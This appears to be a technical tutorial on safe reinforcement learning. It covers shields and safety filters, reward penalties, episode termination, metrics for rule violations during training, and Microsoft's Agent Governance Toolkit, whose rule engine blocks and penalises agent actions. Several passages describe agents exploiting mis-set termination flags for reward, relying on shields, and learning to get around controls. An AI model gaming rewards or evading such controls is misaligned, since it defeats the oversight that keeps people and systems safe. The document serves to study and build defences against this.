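*Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) explains why a shielded agent can fail to learn from its unsafe proposals. Steering proposals of 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 are all executed as 0.4, so they bring the same reward and next state. The researchers call this action aliasing. Even a critic that has learned these values perfectly rates all three proposals equally, so the policy gets no signal that 0.5 is closer to safe than 0.9.

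A penalty restores the difference if it grows with the size of the correction. The usual choice is

penalty = w × (proposed − executed)².

With w = 1, the three proposals receive penalties of 0.01, 0.09 and 0.25, which gives the agent an incentive to move towards the safe range. Fixing the penalty at 1 per intervention would penalise all three equally.

The researchers also compared putting the projection in the environment, as in the wrapper above, with making it the last layer of the policy. As a policy layer, it lets the algorithm calculate how a small change in the proposal affects the executed action. But moving a proposal from 0.90 to 0.89 leaves the executed value at 0.4, so the calculated effect is exactly zero. When the projection is in the environment, the critic's estimate is usually imperfect, and its errors can leave enough of a slope for the policy to follow.

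Markgraf and colleagues prove that the best achievable value is the same whether the rule is enforced in the environment or in the policy. For algorithms such as A2C, which learn only the value of each state, the updates are also identical. With TD3, they found that the environment version usually did better when neither version corrected for aliasing. With penalty terms added to both, at least one form of the policy version always matched or beat the environment version, but it took 3 to 12 times as long to compute. A wrapper, which enforces the rule in the environment, is therefore a sensible starting point.

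With A2C, the penalty clearly improved results on a pendulum and a quadrotor, and slightly on a building's energy system, but it slightly worsened them on a navigation task, where the shortest safe path runs close to obstacles. With the projection in the environment, large penalty weights also made results on the pendulum much worse. A developer still has to tune this penalty, even though the shield already prevents unsafe actions.

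### When a filter leaves the best reward unchanged

A common objection to shields is that they lower the reward an agent can reach. Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, prove that this need not happen. They compare two problems. In one, the agent must find the best policy among those that never enter a failure state. In the other, the agent can propose anything, and a filter corrects unsafe proposals. Their theorem makes three claims:

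1. The agent never enters a failure state, whatever algorithm it uses and however badly it has learned so far.
2. An algorithm that converges on ordinary problems of this type also converges with the filter in place.
3. A policy that is within some margin of the best in the filtered problem is within the same margin of the best safe policy, provided the same filter runs after training.

The third claim depends on how permissive the filter is. Suppose a robot can go left, straight or right, with long-run values of 3, 6 and 10. Only right is unsafe, so the best safe value is 6. If the filter replaces right with straight, the three proposals are worth 3, 6 and 6, and the best is still 6. If an overly strict filter also blocks straight and replaces both blocked actions with left, every proposal is worth 3, and further training cannot raise that to 6.

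A filter is permissive enough for the theorem if it changes an action only when that action could take the system out of the largest set of states from which it can stay safe forever. The filter must also keep the system inside that set. The theorem assumes that every episode starts inside the set, that rewards are bounded, and that the environment's rules do not change over time. It gives no guarantee about how quickly the agent learns.

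Computing the largest safe set exactly becomes impractical beyond about six continuous state variables, according to Oh and colleagues. Their experiments used the Car robot from Safety-Gymnasium, whose observations contain 40 numbers in one task and 72 in the other. They therefore trained a backup policy and a network that estimates safety, and built two filters from them:

- The value-based filter compares the network's estimate with a threshold.
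- The rollout-based filter simulates the proposed action and then up to 100 steps of the backup policy. It accepts the proposal if the robot can come almost to a stop without a violation.

They trained SAC five times per task with each filter. In Goal, the robot had to reach a fixed target without touching four pillars or crossing a wall. In Circle, it had to drive quickly around a circle inside a wall. They compared the results with CPO and with a SAC agent whose episodes ended at the first violation.

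Agents with the rollout-based filter committed no violations in either task. Agents with the value-based filter committed some, because the filter's network makes errors, but fewer than agents trained with either unfiltered method. The filtered agents' final reward matched or exceeded that of the other methods in both tasks. In Circle, the rollout-based filter also made learning much faster, probably because it prevents the many crashes that result from driving fast near a wall.

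These results support the theorem, but the setting was favourable. The pillars and the target stayed in the same place, and the rollout-based filter could test each proposal in a simulator. The violation counts also exclude violations made while training the backup policy, which took 2 million steps, compared with 100,000 for the agent in Goal. A developer with only a real robot would need another way to obtain the filter.

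### Recovery-based shielding

Goodall and Belardinelli (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models*, address systems whose dynamics are not exactly known. Their method starts with a simple backup controller and a small region where that controller is known to keep the system safe. It then learns the dynamics from data using Gaussian processes, statistical models that give a range of uncertainty with each prediction.

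Before each step, the shield does the following:

1. It predicts where the system would go if the agent's action ran once and the backup controller then took over for N steps.
2. It draws a region of uncertainty around each predicted state.
3. It accepts the action if all these regions avoid danger and the last one lies inside the backup controller's safe region. Otherwise, it executes the backup action.

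This lets the agent leave the small safe region as long as it can get back. The guarantee is probabilistic because the predictions are uncertain. If the chance of error is at most 0.0001 per step, the chance of any error in a 1,000-step episode is at most 1,000 × 0.0001 = 0.1, so at least 90% of episodes should be safe. This holds only if the model's uncertainty estimates are accurate.

Goodall and Belardinelli tested the method on ten tasks, with five runs each. By the end of training, the shielded agent had a measured safety probability of 1 on all ten. The table shows the average reward on four of them, with the safety probability in brackets. Dynamic MPS is an earlier shield that receives the exact dynamics and runs without noise.

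| Task | Recovery-based shield | Dynamic MPS | CPO | PPO-Lagrangian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain car | 91.3 (1) | 81.2 (1) | −30.4 (0.995) | 73.2 (0.884) |
| Second obstacle course | 22.9 (1) | 20.2 (1) | 15.3 (0.939) | 34.2 (0) |
| Cart-pole at a target speed | 30.7 (1) | 65.1 (1) | 152 (0.980) | 171 (0.811) |
| Hopper | 1,000 (1) | 1,000 (1) | 1,005 (0.976) | 624 (0) |

The shield did well on the first two tasks, but on the moving cart-pole it earned less than half as much reward as dynamic MPS. Some violations also occurred early in training, before the model had enough data.

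The score on Hopper, a one-legged robot that is supposed to hop forward, is misleadingly high because the shield intervened at every step. The backup controller kept the robot upright and collected the survival bonus of 1 per step. Goodall and Belardinelli attribute this to the simple controller and the small region where it is known to work. In Oh and colleagues' terms, the shield was safe but not nearly permissive enough.

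### Agents without their shield

Another objection, which the theory supports, is that an agent trained with a filter may be unsafe once the filter is removed. If the filter replaces "right" with "straight", an agent that always proposes "right" earns as much reward as one that proposes "straight". Both policies can be optimal with the filter, but only the second is safe without it. The theorem of Oh and colleagues therefore covers only policies used with their filter.

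Goodall and Belardinelli tested the learned policy without the shield during training, and it was still unsafe at the end. The policy had learned from runs simulated with the Gaussian processes. These runs earned no reward after the first unsafe step, so training gave the policy some incentive to avoid danger.

Agents can also remain dependent on a shield when its actions conflict with the task. In *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition*, Cao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained an agent to balance a pole on a cart while moving the cart to a target. The backup controller always steered the cart to position 0. When the target was also 0, the agent needed the backup less over time. When the target was 0.1 or 0.2 metres away, the rate of interventions stopped falling after about 20,000 steps, and the critic's errors rose sharply.

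On the other side, penalties can reduce the dependence. In the experiments of Krasowski and colleagues, agents with an intervention penalty triggered the shield least often. Cao and colleagues got a similar result without a penalty, by replacing the sudden switch with a gradual one. Their method, AutoSafe, executes

(1 − λ) × proposed action + λ × backup action.

The backup action's weight, λ, is 0 when the system is well inside its safe region and rises to 1 at the edge. If the policy proposes 0.5 and the backup proposes 0, a λ of 0.2 gives an executed action of 0.4. Until λ reaches 1, changing the proposal still changes the executed action, so the agent keeps learning from its choices. The agent also learns how late the backup should step in, which depends on a sharpness setting. Halfway to the edge, λ is about 0.27 with a setting of 2 and about 0.05 with a setting of 6.

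In the cart-pole experiment, λ fell during training for all three targets. AutoSafe also had no violations on any of four simulated tasks. On a quadrotor, it scored 741, compared with 17.5 for a shield that switched abruptly to the same kind of backup. Its advantage was less clear on a four-legged robot, where it scored 2,015 against 1,881 but results varied by several hundred between runs. On a blood-glucose task, the abrupt shield did slightly better.

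A policy that needs fewer interventions may still be unsafe without the backup. If it needs help once in 10,000 steps, it may still crash at that step. Cao and colleagues show that the agent relies less on the backup, but not that it can do without it.

The objection is therefore largely right about removing the shield, but it is a weak reason not to use one. Developers should treat the shield and the policy as one system and keep the same shield running after training. If that is impossible, for example because the shield needs a simulator, they should penalise interventions and then test the policy alone in simulation. Recording every rejected proposal during training also helps show how much the agent depends on the shield, since the count of executed violations would be zero regardless.

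### Ending the episode as a consequence

A wrapper can end the episode by setting a flag when it detects a violation. This method needs neither a model nor a special algorithm. Because the violation has already happened, ending the episode can only discourage later ones, and how well it does so depends on which flag the wrapper sets and on the reward.

Suppose a robot receives a reward of 1 per step with a discount factor of 0.99, so its future rewards have a discounted total of 100, as in the CartPole example. It then finds a forbidden shortcut that gives a reward of 20 immediately and ends the episode.

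| Choice | Reward now | Future the algorithm counts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the rule | 1 | 0.99 × 100 = 99 | 100 |
| Take the shortcut, with termination | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| Take the shortcut, with truncation | 20 | 0.99 × 100 = 99 | 119 |

With termination, breaking the rule lowers the robot's return by 80. With truncation, the algorithm adds an estimate of future rewards, so breaking the rule appears to raise the return by 19. The wrong flag therefore removes the whole deterrent, although the episodes look the same in a recording. The exact figure depends on the value the algorithm assigns to the state after the violation. It has no data on what follows that state, so it estimates the value from similar states, which may well be worth about 100.

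When rewards are negative, ending the episode after a violation can encourage violations. Suppose a robot receives −0.1 per step, as an incentive to hurry, and has 100 steps left. Following the rule gives a total reward of −10, while a violation that incurs a penalty of 5 and ends the episode gives −5. With a discount factor of 0.99, the total for following the rule is about −6.3, which is still worse than −5. Without discounting, the violation gives a higher total whenever more than 50 steps remain, so the robot would break the rule early in an episode and obey it near the end.

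A penalty above 10 would fix this example. Adding 0.2 to the reward at each step would also work, because the remaining steps would then be worth +10. But if the episode also ends when the robot reaches its goal, a positive reward per step may teach it to delay. Another solution is to treat the ending as a truncation. The algorithm would then count the remaining steps as well as the penalty, for a total of about −15, so ending the episode early would no longer help the robot.

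The choice of flag therefore depends on the purpose of ending the episode. If losing future reward is meant to be the punishment, the environment should set `terminated`, and the expected future reward must be positive. If the environment only needs a reset after a crash, `truncated` is safer, with a separate cost signal or penalty for the crash.

In experiments by Oh and colleagues, the SAC agent without a filter received no safety signal other than termination. Its violations became rarer as it learned, and its final reward on Goal was about the same as with the filters. But it had to break the rules many times first, and on Circle it had the most violations of any method they tested.

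Termination also changes the effect of a cost budget. If every violation adds 1 to the cost and ends the episode, no episode can have a total cost above 1. A budget of 25 per episode would then have no effect, because even an agent that crashed in every episode would stay within it.

An early-terminated Markov decision process avoids this by ending the episode only when the total cost exceeds the budget. The agent can use the whole budget but loses any later reward if it goes over. As with other limits on total cost, it may need to observe how much of the budget remains. Ending the episode also needs its own penalty, because the agent may have little reward left to lose. For example, if the delivery robot with two trips and a budget of 1 takes the short route twice, it goes over budget only on the last trip and still earns 20. Obeying the limit earns 16, so the penalty has to be above 4.

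Another difficulty is that an untrained agent may break the rule within a few steps and rarely see the rest of the task. Constraints as Terminations, a method developed for walking robots, addresses this by giving each violation a probability of termination, δ, that grows with the size of the breach. The algorithm reduces the reward from that step onwards by the fraction δ, without having to stop the simulation. If that reward is 100, a small breach with δ = 0.1 leaves 90, and a larger one with δ = 0.5 leaves 50. The agent can therefore tell a slight breach from a serious one, which it cannot do from an ordinary termination flag.

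In Gymnasium, terminated is either true or false, so a wrapper can approximate a fractional termination value δ by ending the episode at random with probability δ. Using δ directly requires an algorithm that accepts fractions. Both approaches work only if future rewards are positive. If the remaining steps are worth −10, a violation with δ = 0.5 halves the loss to −5, and the agent gains more from a serious violation than from a slight one.

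## Safe exploration: counting violations during training

A policy that stays within its budget after training may have broken the rule thousands of times while learning. In a simulator this usually does no harm, but on a real robot each mistake can injure people or damage equipment nearby. Safe exploration means keeping violations low from the first episode onwards.

"The agent complies" can therefore mean two things. Let πₙ be the policy that the agent uses in training episode n, and N the last episode. Compliance after training requires only that the expected cost of π_N is at most d. Compliance during training requires

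expected cost of πₙ ≤ d, for every n from 1 to N.

CRAX's percentages of safe cases, like most benchmark results, support only the first claim. Both are claims about averages, not about single episodes.

### Why an agent without prior knowledge breaks rules

A short argument suggests that some violations are unavoidable:

1. To avoid unsafe actions, the agent has to learn which actions are unsafe.
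2. Its only evidence is the cost.
3. The environment reports a cost only after a violation.

An agent that knows nothing at the start therefore can't be sure of avoiding violations. Suppose it has to press one of two buttons and doesn't know which one is unsafe. If it presses the left button with probability q, the chance of a violation is q if the left button is unsafe and 1 − q if the right one is. At least one of these is 50% or more, so no way of choosing is safe in both cases.

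*Safe Exploration Incurs Nearly No Additional Sample Complexity for Reward-free RL* (2022) accepts this conclusion and assumes that the agent starts with a safe policy, because the agent could not ensure zero violations without one. In practice, one violation is rarely enough to learn from. *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces* (2018) notes that a penalty in the reward does not help at first, because the agent must break the rule often enough for the penalty to spread through its value estimates.

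The third premise is false if the environment warns the agent before it reaches the limit. An event cost that jumps from 0 to 1 gives no warning, but in the island gridworld the agent receives its distance from the water at every step. Leike and colleagues note that it could use this distance to act safely while learning. To do so, it also needs to know how quickly the distance can change. If it is three cells away and can move only one cell per step, its next two moves cannot take it into the water.

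A budget has a similar effect. If the budget is a total cost of 25 per episode, an agent can drive through a hazard once, receive a cost of 1, and learn from it without exceeding the budget. The argument is therefore strongest when the budget is zero.

The 2018 paper on continuous actions uses warnings of this kind. Before reinforcement learning starts, its method trains a model on data from random actions to predict the safety measurements one step ahead. The data-collection episodes ended at a time limit or at a violation, so this stage could produce violations that a count starting later would miss.

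The second premise is false if the agent has other evidence. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) gives the example of someone who wants to learn about tigers and can buy either a tiger or a book about tigers. Like the book, demonstrations, a simulator or a model of the system can each provide that evidence.

How much such knowledge helps depends on its accuracy. In *Safeguarded Progress in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), an agent starts with beliefs about where its actions lead and rejects actions that seem too risky. With highly accurate beliefs and a strict risk limit, it almost never entered an unsafe state, and it learned faster than in any other set-up tested. But accurate beliefs probably also led the agent into states bordering unsafe ones, where a less well-informed agent would not have gone. From there, the agent could slip into an unsafe state by chance.

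The first premise is false if another component can identify what is unsafe, because the agent then does not need to. A shield with a correct model can block every unsafe action, and a policy already known to be safe can take over when the agent is uncertain.

A safe policy is of limited help because an agent that only follows it learns little. According to *Learning When Not to Learn* (2025), proofs of zero violation with a safe policy as the fallback generally also require an upper bound on the violation at any one step and a fallback that meets the limit by a known margin.

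A simple scheme shows why both matter. Suppose the budget is 25 per episode, the fallback policy has an average cost of 15, and an untested policy could have a cost of up to 1,000. If the agent uses the untested policy in a fraction p of episodes, chosen at random, its expected cost is at most

15(1 − p) + 1,000p = 15 + 985p.

This stays within 25 if p is at most about 1%. If the fallback had a cost of 25, the agent could never try anything else. If the untested policy's cost had no upper bound, no p above zero would be safe. The guarantee covers only the average cost, so an individual test episode could still have a cost far above 25.

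An agent that starts with partial knowledge of which actions are safe can still commit a small number of violations during training. In *On exploration requirements for learning safety constraints* (2021), an agent started with an estimate of the safe actions and corrected it as it went. In one small example, it collected 196 samples and entered the failure set four times, the last in episode 15. Its final policy was safe from nearly every state where safety was possible.

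All these exceptions give the agent some knowledge that it did not gain by breaking the rule. The argument therefore holds for an agent that starts with no knowledge, such as a standard algorithm with a random neural network. Sootla and colleagues say that it is nearly impossible for such agents to avoid all violations, so the realistic aim is to reduce their number.

### Measuring violations over a whole training run

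Ray and colleagues proposed the cost rate as the standard measure for Safety Gym:

cost rate = total cost during training / total number of steps.

The cost rate is meant to cover everything the agent did during training, not just separate test episodes. With episodes of 1,000 steps and a budget of 25, a cost rate of 0.025 or less means that the average cost per training episode was within the budget.

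The Lagrangian methods did much better on final cost than on cost rate. By the end of training, both had almost none of PPO's excess over the budget, but PPO-Lagrangian's cost rate was 24.5% of PPO's and TRPO-Lagrangian's was 26.5%. The comparison is not exact, because the cost rate also includes costs that the budget allows.

Tomilin and colleagues use a different measure in CRAX, which counts only the excess. If C(t) is the average cost per episode after t training steps, and training runs from T₀ to T₁, then

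cumulative violation = 1/(d(T₁ − T₀)) × ∫ max(C(t) − d, 0) dt.

The integral adds up the excess across the whole run. Dividing by the length of training gives the average excess, and dividing by d expresses it as a fraction of the budget. A value of 0 means the average cost never exceeded the budget, and a value of 1 means the average excess equaled the budget.

The table shows three invented training runs with a budget of 25 and episodes of 1,000 steps. The second column gives the average cost per episode in each quarter of training.

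| Run | Cost in each quarter | Final cost | Cost rate | Cumulative violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 20, 20, 20, 20 | 20 | 0.02 | 0 |
| Gradual improvement | 40, 20, 10, 10 | 10 | 0.02 | 0.15 |
| Early burst | 80, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0.02 | 0.55 |

For the gradual run, the excess is 15 in the first quarter and zero afterwards. The average excess is 15/4 = 3.75, and 3.75/25 = 0.15.

All three runs caused the same total cost, so their cost rates are equal. The early-burst run has the safest final policy but the worst cumulative violation. Ray and colleagues admit that the cost rate does not distinguish a stable run from one with large swings, and that averaging over a very long run can hide a bad start.

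They nevertheless argue for counting all costs, because equal total costs usually mean equal harm. This is the better choice if each unit of cost is an injury or a broken vase. Cumulative violation is more informative if harm begins only above the budget, as with a motor that tolerates some wear.

Both measures treat 50 separate violations like one violation that lasts 50 steps. Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker (2024), in *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning*, argue that long violations are more harmful, and also less useful to the agent, because brief ones near the boundary show it more precisely where the limit lies. Their measure is the expected maximum consecutive cost steps, or EMCC. To calculate it:

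1. Divide training into thirds.
2. For each episode, find the longest unbroken run of steps with a cost, and divide it by the length of the episode.
3. For each batch of episodes between policy updates, take the highest of these values.
4. In each third, keep only the worst batches, such as the worst 10%, and average them.

If a batch contains two 50-step episodes whose longest violations last 8 and 3 steps, the episodes' values are 0.16 and 0.06, and the batch counts as 0.16.

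Eckel and colleagues tested the measure on a small task they designed, in which an agent tries to get close to the centre of a forbidden circle. Each episode lasts up to 50 steps and has a cost limit of 5. The table shows results for three of the five algorithms at the hardest level, averaged over three training runs. WCSAC is a Lagrangian method that limits the average cost of the worst half of episodes.

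| Algorithm | Cost rate | EMCC, first third | EMCC, second third | EMCC, last third | Final cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | 0.11 | 0.47 | 0.31 | 0.20 | 8.28 |
| WCSAC | 0.11 | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.50 | 0.01 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.21 | 0.42 | 0.19 | 0.19 | 9.00 |

CPO and WCSAC have the same cost rate, but WCSAC's worst violations in the last third took up half of an episode, while CPO's took up a fifth. This difference is more convincing because CPO collected ten episodes per batch and WCSAC only one, and the highest of ten values tends to be larger than a single value.

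A low EMCC can be misleading. TRPO-Lagrangian had the lowest values in the table, although it broke the rule by driving straight through the circle. Because the straight path is short, the agent spent only about 9 of the 50 steps inside, which gives an EMCC of 0.18. Eckel and colleagues recommend also checking the cost curve, which in this case stayed above the limit.

EMCC does correct one error in ordinary cost curves, which can make a robot look safer because its episodes end early. A robot that breaks the rule on 20 steps and falls over at step 25 has a lower cost per episode than one with 40 violations in 1,000 steps, even though the first robot spent 80% of its time in violation and the second only 4%. Eckel and colleagues found a similar case with the one-legged Hopper robot. Early in training, TRPO-Lagrangian had a lower cost per episode than a rival method, but its episodes were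 much shorter and its EMCC was higher (0.85 against 0.76). The cost rate avoids this error too, because it also divides by the number of steps.

### Violations during training in CRAX

Tomilin and colleagues measured cumulative violation for four of their algorithms on the easiest level of each task. They also measured how quickly each algorithm learned, using the area under its reward curve as a fraction of the best final reward. An algorithm scores close to 1 if it reaches that reward almost immediately.

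P3O had the highest average learning score, 0.59, compared with 0.51 for PPO-Lagrangian and 0.48 for the PID version. It also had the highest cumulative violation on every task except Point Circle, possibly because its penalty weight starts so low that it needs 49 increases to reach 1. Until then, the agent can learn the task with little regard for cost.

The difference between final and training compliance was largest on Humanoid Velocity. All four algorithms finished within the budget of 25, with costs between 3.1 and 19.3, but three of them exceeded it during training, which the table of final results does not show. P3O's excess averaged more than 25 per episode. Over its 500 million training steps, or at least 250,000 episodes of up to 2,000 steps, that adds up to more than 6 million units of cost.

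FOCOPS was the exception and never exceeded the budget on this task. However, it barely learned to walk, with a final reward of 228 compared with 2,443 for PPO-Lagrangian. A robot that hardly moves stays under the speed limit, so this result is weak evidence about safe exploration.

No algorithm ever exceeded the budget on Humanoid Height and Walker Pathway, where even unconstrained PPO ends within it, but all four clearly exceeded it on Point Push and Point Circle. Tomilin and colleagues explain that the agent first has to discover which behaviour is unsafe, as expected from the argument above.

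They also tested two ways of preparing an agent for the hardest levels. In curriculum learning, the agent trains on the easy, medium and hard versions in turn, with a third of the steps on each. In transfer, unconstrained PPO trains on the hard version for the first half of the steps, and a safe algorithm then continues from its policy for the second half.

| Task, hardest level | Curriculum | Transfer |
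|---|---|---|
| Point Goal | No improvement | No improvement |
| Reacher Reach | Better for all except PPO-PID | All except FOCOPS broke the limit |
| Walker Pathway | Better | Better |
| Humanoid Height | Better | No improvement |

On Pathway, direct training produced overcautious policies that left much of the budget unused, and the transferred policies used more of it. But the first half of transfer training is done without the rule, so transfer is unsuitable for safe exploration on a real robot and makes sense only if that half takes place in a simulator. On the hardest version of Reacher Reach, unconstrained PPO still had an average cost of 105.6 at the end of training, more than four times the budget.

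### Starting with a stricter budget

Simmer, a method by Sootla and colleagues, raises the budget gradually during training and does not need a model or a safe policy. On Safety Gym tasks with the Point and Car robots, it had a lower cost rate than every method they compared it with, including the PID Lagrangian method it builds on. They ran each task with five random seeds.

Part of this advantage comes from the schedule. If its four stages were equally long and the agent used its whole budget in each, its average cost would be (10 + 15 + 20 + 25)/4 = 17.5 per episode. An agent that used a budget of 25 throughout would average 25. The cost rates would be 0.0175 and 0.025, although neither agent would have exceeded the final budget. A lower cost rate does mean fewer unsafe steps, but it does not show that Simmer exceeded the final budget less often.

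Sootla and colleagues suggest that a strict budget helps because the agent quickly learns to avoid extremely unsafe actions. They see no way to eliminate the early burst of violations without assuming more about the environment.

### Learning a cautious model

An agent that learns a model of its environment can test new behaviour in the model before trying it in the environment itself. *Safe Exploration Using Bayesian World Models and Log-Barrier Optimization* (As, Krause and Sukhija, 2024) combines such a model with a cautious way of updating the policy. The method, CERL, was an early demonstration of this approach on tasks where the agent has only camera images.

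CERL trains several neural networks to predict what will happen next. Their predictions tend to differ where the agent has little experience. The method estimates a policy's cost with each network and uses the highest estimate. If five networks give estimates of 12, 13, 14, 15 and 22, CERL uses 22.

It then improves the policy with a log barrier, which maximises

expected reward + η × log(d − predicted cost).

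The logarithm falls towards minus infinity as the predicted cost approaches the budget d. The penalty grows with cost at a rate of η divided by the remaining margin. With η = 1, that rate is 0.1 when the margin is 10, 1 when it is 1, and 10 when it is 0.1. The rate therefore rises before the cost reaches the budget, whereas a Lagrange multiplier normally rises only once the cost is over budget. The barrier needs a starting policy that is already within the budget, because the logarithm of a negative number is undefined.

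The experiments used Safety Gym's three tasks with the Point robot and extra obstacles, a budget of 25, and five training runs of 5 million steps each. CERL was the only method that stayed within the budget throughout. CPO and LAMBDA, an earlier model-based method, took about 1.5 million steps, or 1,500 episodes, to comply. CERL's final performance was close to LAMBDA's, but slightly worse on the Goal task.

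The evidence is limited to average costs, which the researchers estimated from ten episodes after each stage of training, so an occasional bad episode could have gone unnoticed. The optimiser's theoretical guarantee assumes a smooth environment, a safe starting policy and accurate gradient estimates. The researchers consider these assumptions practically impossible to verify in general. They note that many real applications also need limits on individual states.

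### Starting from a safe policy

*Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) starts from a cautious policy that works, though not very well. A developer might train this policy in a simulator or from recorded data. The method, SOOPER, uses it as a fallback and gradually learns a better one.

Before each step, SOOPER adds the cost so far in the episode to a pessimistic estimate of the cost still to come if the agent takes its proposed action and the fallback policy then takes over. If the sum reaches the budget, the fallback acts instead. Leaving out discounting, the check is

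```
if spent + pessimistic_cost(state, action) >= budget:
    action = fallback(state)
```

Suppose the budget is 25, the agent has used 12, and the model predicts a further cost of 8 for either of two actions. The agent has often tried the first action, so the method adds only 3 for uncertainty, and the total of 23 is acceptable. The second action is unfamiliar, so the method adds 7. The total of 27 exceeds the budget, and the fallback policy takes over. As the model improves, the additions shrink and the agent can try more actions.

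SOOPER's check resembles the recovery-based shield, but tests whether the episode will stay within a budget rather than whether the system will stay out of dangerous states.

The new policy trains inside the learned model, where unsafe actions do no harm. A simulated episode ends whenever the fallback would have taken over, and the agent then receives a cautious estimate of the reward the fallback would have earned from there. If that estimate is 40 and the agent could safely earn 55 by continuing, it has an incentive to avoid triggering the fallback. If no safe alternative earns more than 40, the agent should let the fallback take over. Using this estimate avoids having to tune a termination penalty by hand. The agent also gets a bonus for visiting situations where the model is uncertain, so it collects data that will make more actions acceptable.

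Wendl and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the expected cost stays within the budget in every training episode. They also prove that the average reward lost per episode, compared with the best safe policy, shrinks towards zero as training continues. The proof assumes that the fallback policy is safe, that the model's uncertainty estimates are reliable, and that the system changes smoothly with known bounds. The working version uses neural networks, for which these conditions hold only approximately.

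In the experiments, all methods started from the same fallback policy, which the researchers had trained on altered versions of five simulated tasks. Each method then continued training on the true versions. The researchers recorded the largest average cost at any point in training, which is a stricter test than an average over the whole run. SOOPER stayed within the limit on all five tasks, and on each one it earned about as much reward as any other method that complied, or more.

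It also stayed within the limit on two other simulated tasks, one with camera images and one with a fallback policy trained on 2 million recorded steps. The count excludes any violations that occurred while recording those steps.

The strongest evidence comes from a real remote-controlled race car, which had to reach a goal behind three tyres without hitting them. The car received 60 commands per second, and delays in its controls and position measurements made the task harder. Its fallback policy came from a physics simulator. Over five training runs, the final policy earned about twice the fallback's reward, and the measured cost met the constraint throughout.

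This is a single task with a clear starting point and a fallback good enough to avoid the tyres. Wendl and colleagues leave two cases to future work: limits on particular states, and agents that have to learn in one run without resets.

### What the environment has to supply

These methods need more from an environment than a cost signal.

| Method | What the developer has to provide |
|---|---|
| Curriculum learning | Easier versions of the task with the same actions and observations |
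| Simmer | A budget that the training code can change, and the remaining budget in the observation |
| CERL | A cost at every step, and a starting policy within the budget |
| SOOPER | A running total of the cost, a fallback policy that can take over at any step, and resets to suitable starting states |

A reset is simple in a simulator, where the code puts the robot back at its starting position. A real car has to drive back, or someone has to carry it. If it drives, it can hit a tyre on the way, so the rules should also apply during the reset, and the log should include any violations that occur then.

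A fallback policy also needs testing from the states in which it will take over. A policy that is safe when it drives from the starting line may not be able to stop a car moving at full speed towards a tyre. SOOPER's cost estimate is supposed to detect this, but it can do so only if the model is accurate in those states.

To measure violations during training, the environment or its wrapper should log the episode number, the cost for each rule and the executed action at every step, and the reason each episode ended. Episode cost totals and lengths are enough to compute the cost rate and cumulative violation. Computing EMCC also requires the order of the steps and a record of which episodes belong to the same policy update.

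If the budget changes during training, the log should also include the budget in force. Under Simmer's first budget of 10, an episode with a cost of 20 exceeds the current limit but not the final limit of 25, and a developer may want to count violations of each limit.

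## Microsoft's GovernedEnvironment, step by step

Microsoft released the Agent Governance Toolkit in April 2026 as open-source software for controlling language-model agents that use tools. Its central package, Agent OS, is a rule engine that checks each action before it runs. One rule might forbid commands that delete database tables, and another might limit an agent's spending to $100. (Microsoft calls the rules "policies" and the engine a "kernel".)

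One of the toolkit's seven packages applies the rule engine to reinforcement learning. The package blocks actions, subtracts penalties, ends episodes and keeps a log, combining methods that researchers usually study separately. Microsoft's *Introducing the Agent Governance Toolkit* claims that the package ensures zero violations during training.

The package shares the name Agent Lightning with a different Microsoft product, a trainer that improves existing agents by reinforcement learning without extensive changes to their code. Microsoft Research's *Agent Lightning* describes this trainer, which connects to an agent where the agent calls its language model. *Agent Lightning v1.0* (2026) presents an August 2026 version of the trainer with about 3,500 lines of code.

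The trainer updates the model. The toolkit's package supplies rule checks, rewards and logs, and a developer can use it with that trainer or another one. In Python, the trainer is `agentlightning` and the governance package is `agent_lightning_gov`. The governance package has three main parts:

- GovernedEnvironment has Gymnasium's reset and step functions.
- GovernedRunner runs a task through the rule engine and returns a record of the result and any violations.
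- PolicyReward turns that record into a reward.

### Why the designers chose penalties

Microsoft's *ADR-0024*, a record of the design decision, lists three risks of training without governance: the agent may earn more reward by breaking rules, it may learn to get around the controls, and the training data may include unsafe sequences of actions. The designers wanted to discourage violations during training, not only block them once the agent is in use. They chose penalties partly because these work with any algorithm that learns from a single reward number, although a fixed penalty cannot keep violations within a chosen limit.

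The decision record also makes the overly strong claim that critical violations "prevent unsafe exploration entirely" because they end the episode. The episode ends only after the agent has attempted the action, so only the rule engine's block can protect against that action. Less serious violations do not end the episode.

Using the same rule engine during and after training is a better-supported choice. Oh and colleagues' theorem on safety filters applies only to policies that keep their filter after training, and an agent trained with Agent OS can do so.

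### One call to step

The developer gives GovernedEnvironment a rule engine, which carries out the actions, and can add a function that generates tasks and another that computes the task reward. GovernedEnvironment does not wrap an existing Gymnasium environment.

Microsoft's *Agent Lightning Fast-Path* (2025), the draft specification for the package, sets out the order of operations. In simplified form, with the default values, it is:

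```
def step(action):
    step_count += 1
    result, success = engine.execute(action)
    violations = collect_violations()

    reward = task_reward(state, action, result) - 0.1
    for v in violations:
        if v.severity == "critical": reward -= 100
        elif v.severity == "high":   reward -= 50
        else:                        reward -= 10

    total_reward += reward
    terminated = any(v.severity == "critical" for v in violations)
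    truncated = step_count >= 100
    if success and not violations:
        reward += 10
    return next_state, reward, terminated, truncated, info
```

The base penalty is 10 per violation. The environment multiplies it by ten for critical violations and by five for high-severity ones, but treats medium and low violations alike.

Suppose an agent writes the database command `DROP TABLE users`, which would delete the `users` table. The rule engine blocks the command and reports a critical violation. The command returns no result, so the task reward is 0. The environment subtracts 0.1 for the step and 100 for the violation, sets `terminated` to true, and puts the violation in `info`.

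In Microsoft's *Tutorial 15 — RL Training Governance*, the default task reward is 1 if the action returns any result and 0 otherwise. The table combines this reward with the other defaults and assumes that a blocked action returns no result.

| Outcome of the step | Reward | Does the episode end? |
|---|---|---|
| Result, no violation | 1 − 0.1 + 10 = 10.9 | No |
| Error, no violation | −0.1 | No |
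| Low or medium violation, blocked | −0.1 − 10 = −10.1 | No |
| Low or medium violation, allowed with a warning | 1 − 0.1 − 10 = −9.1 | No |
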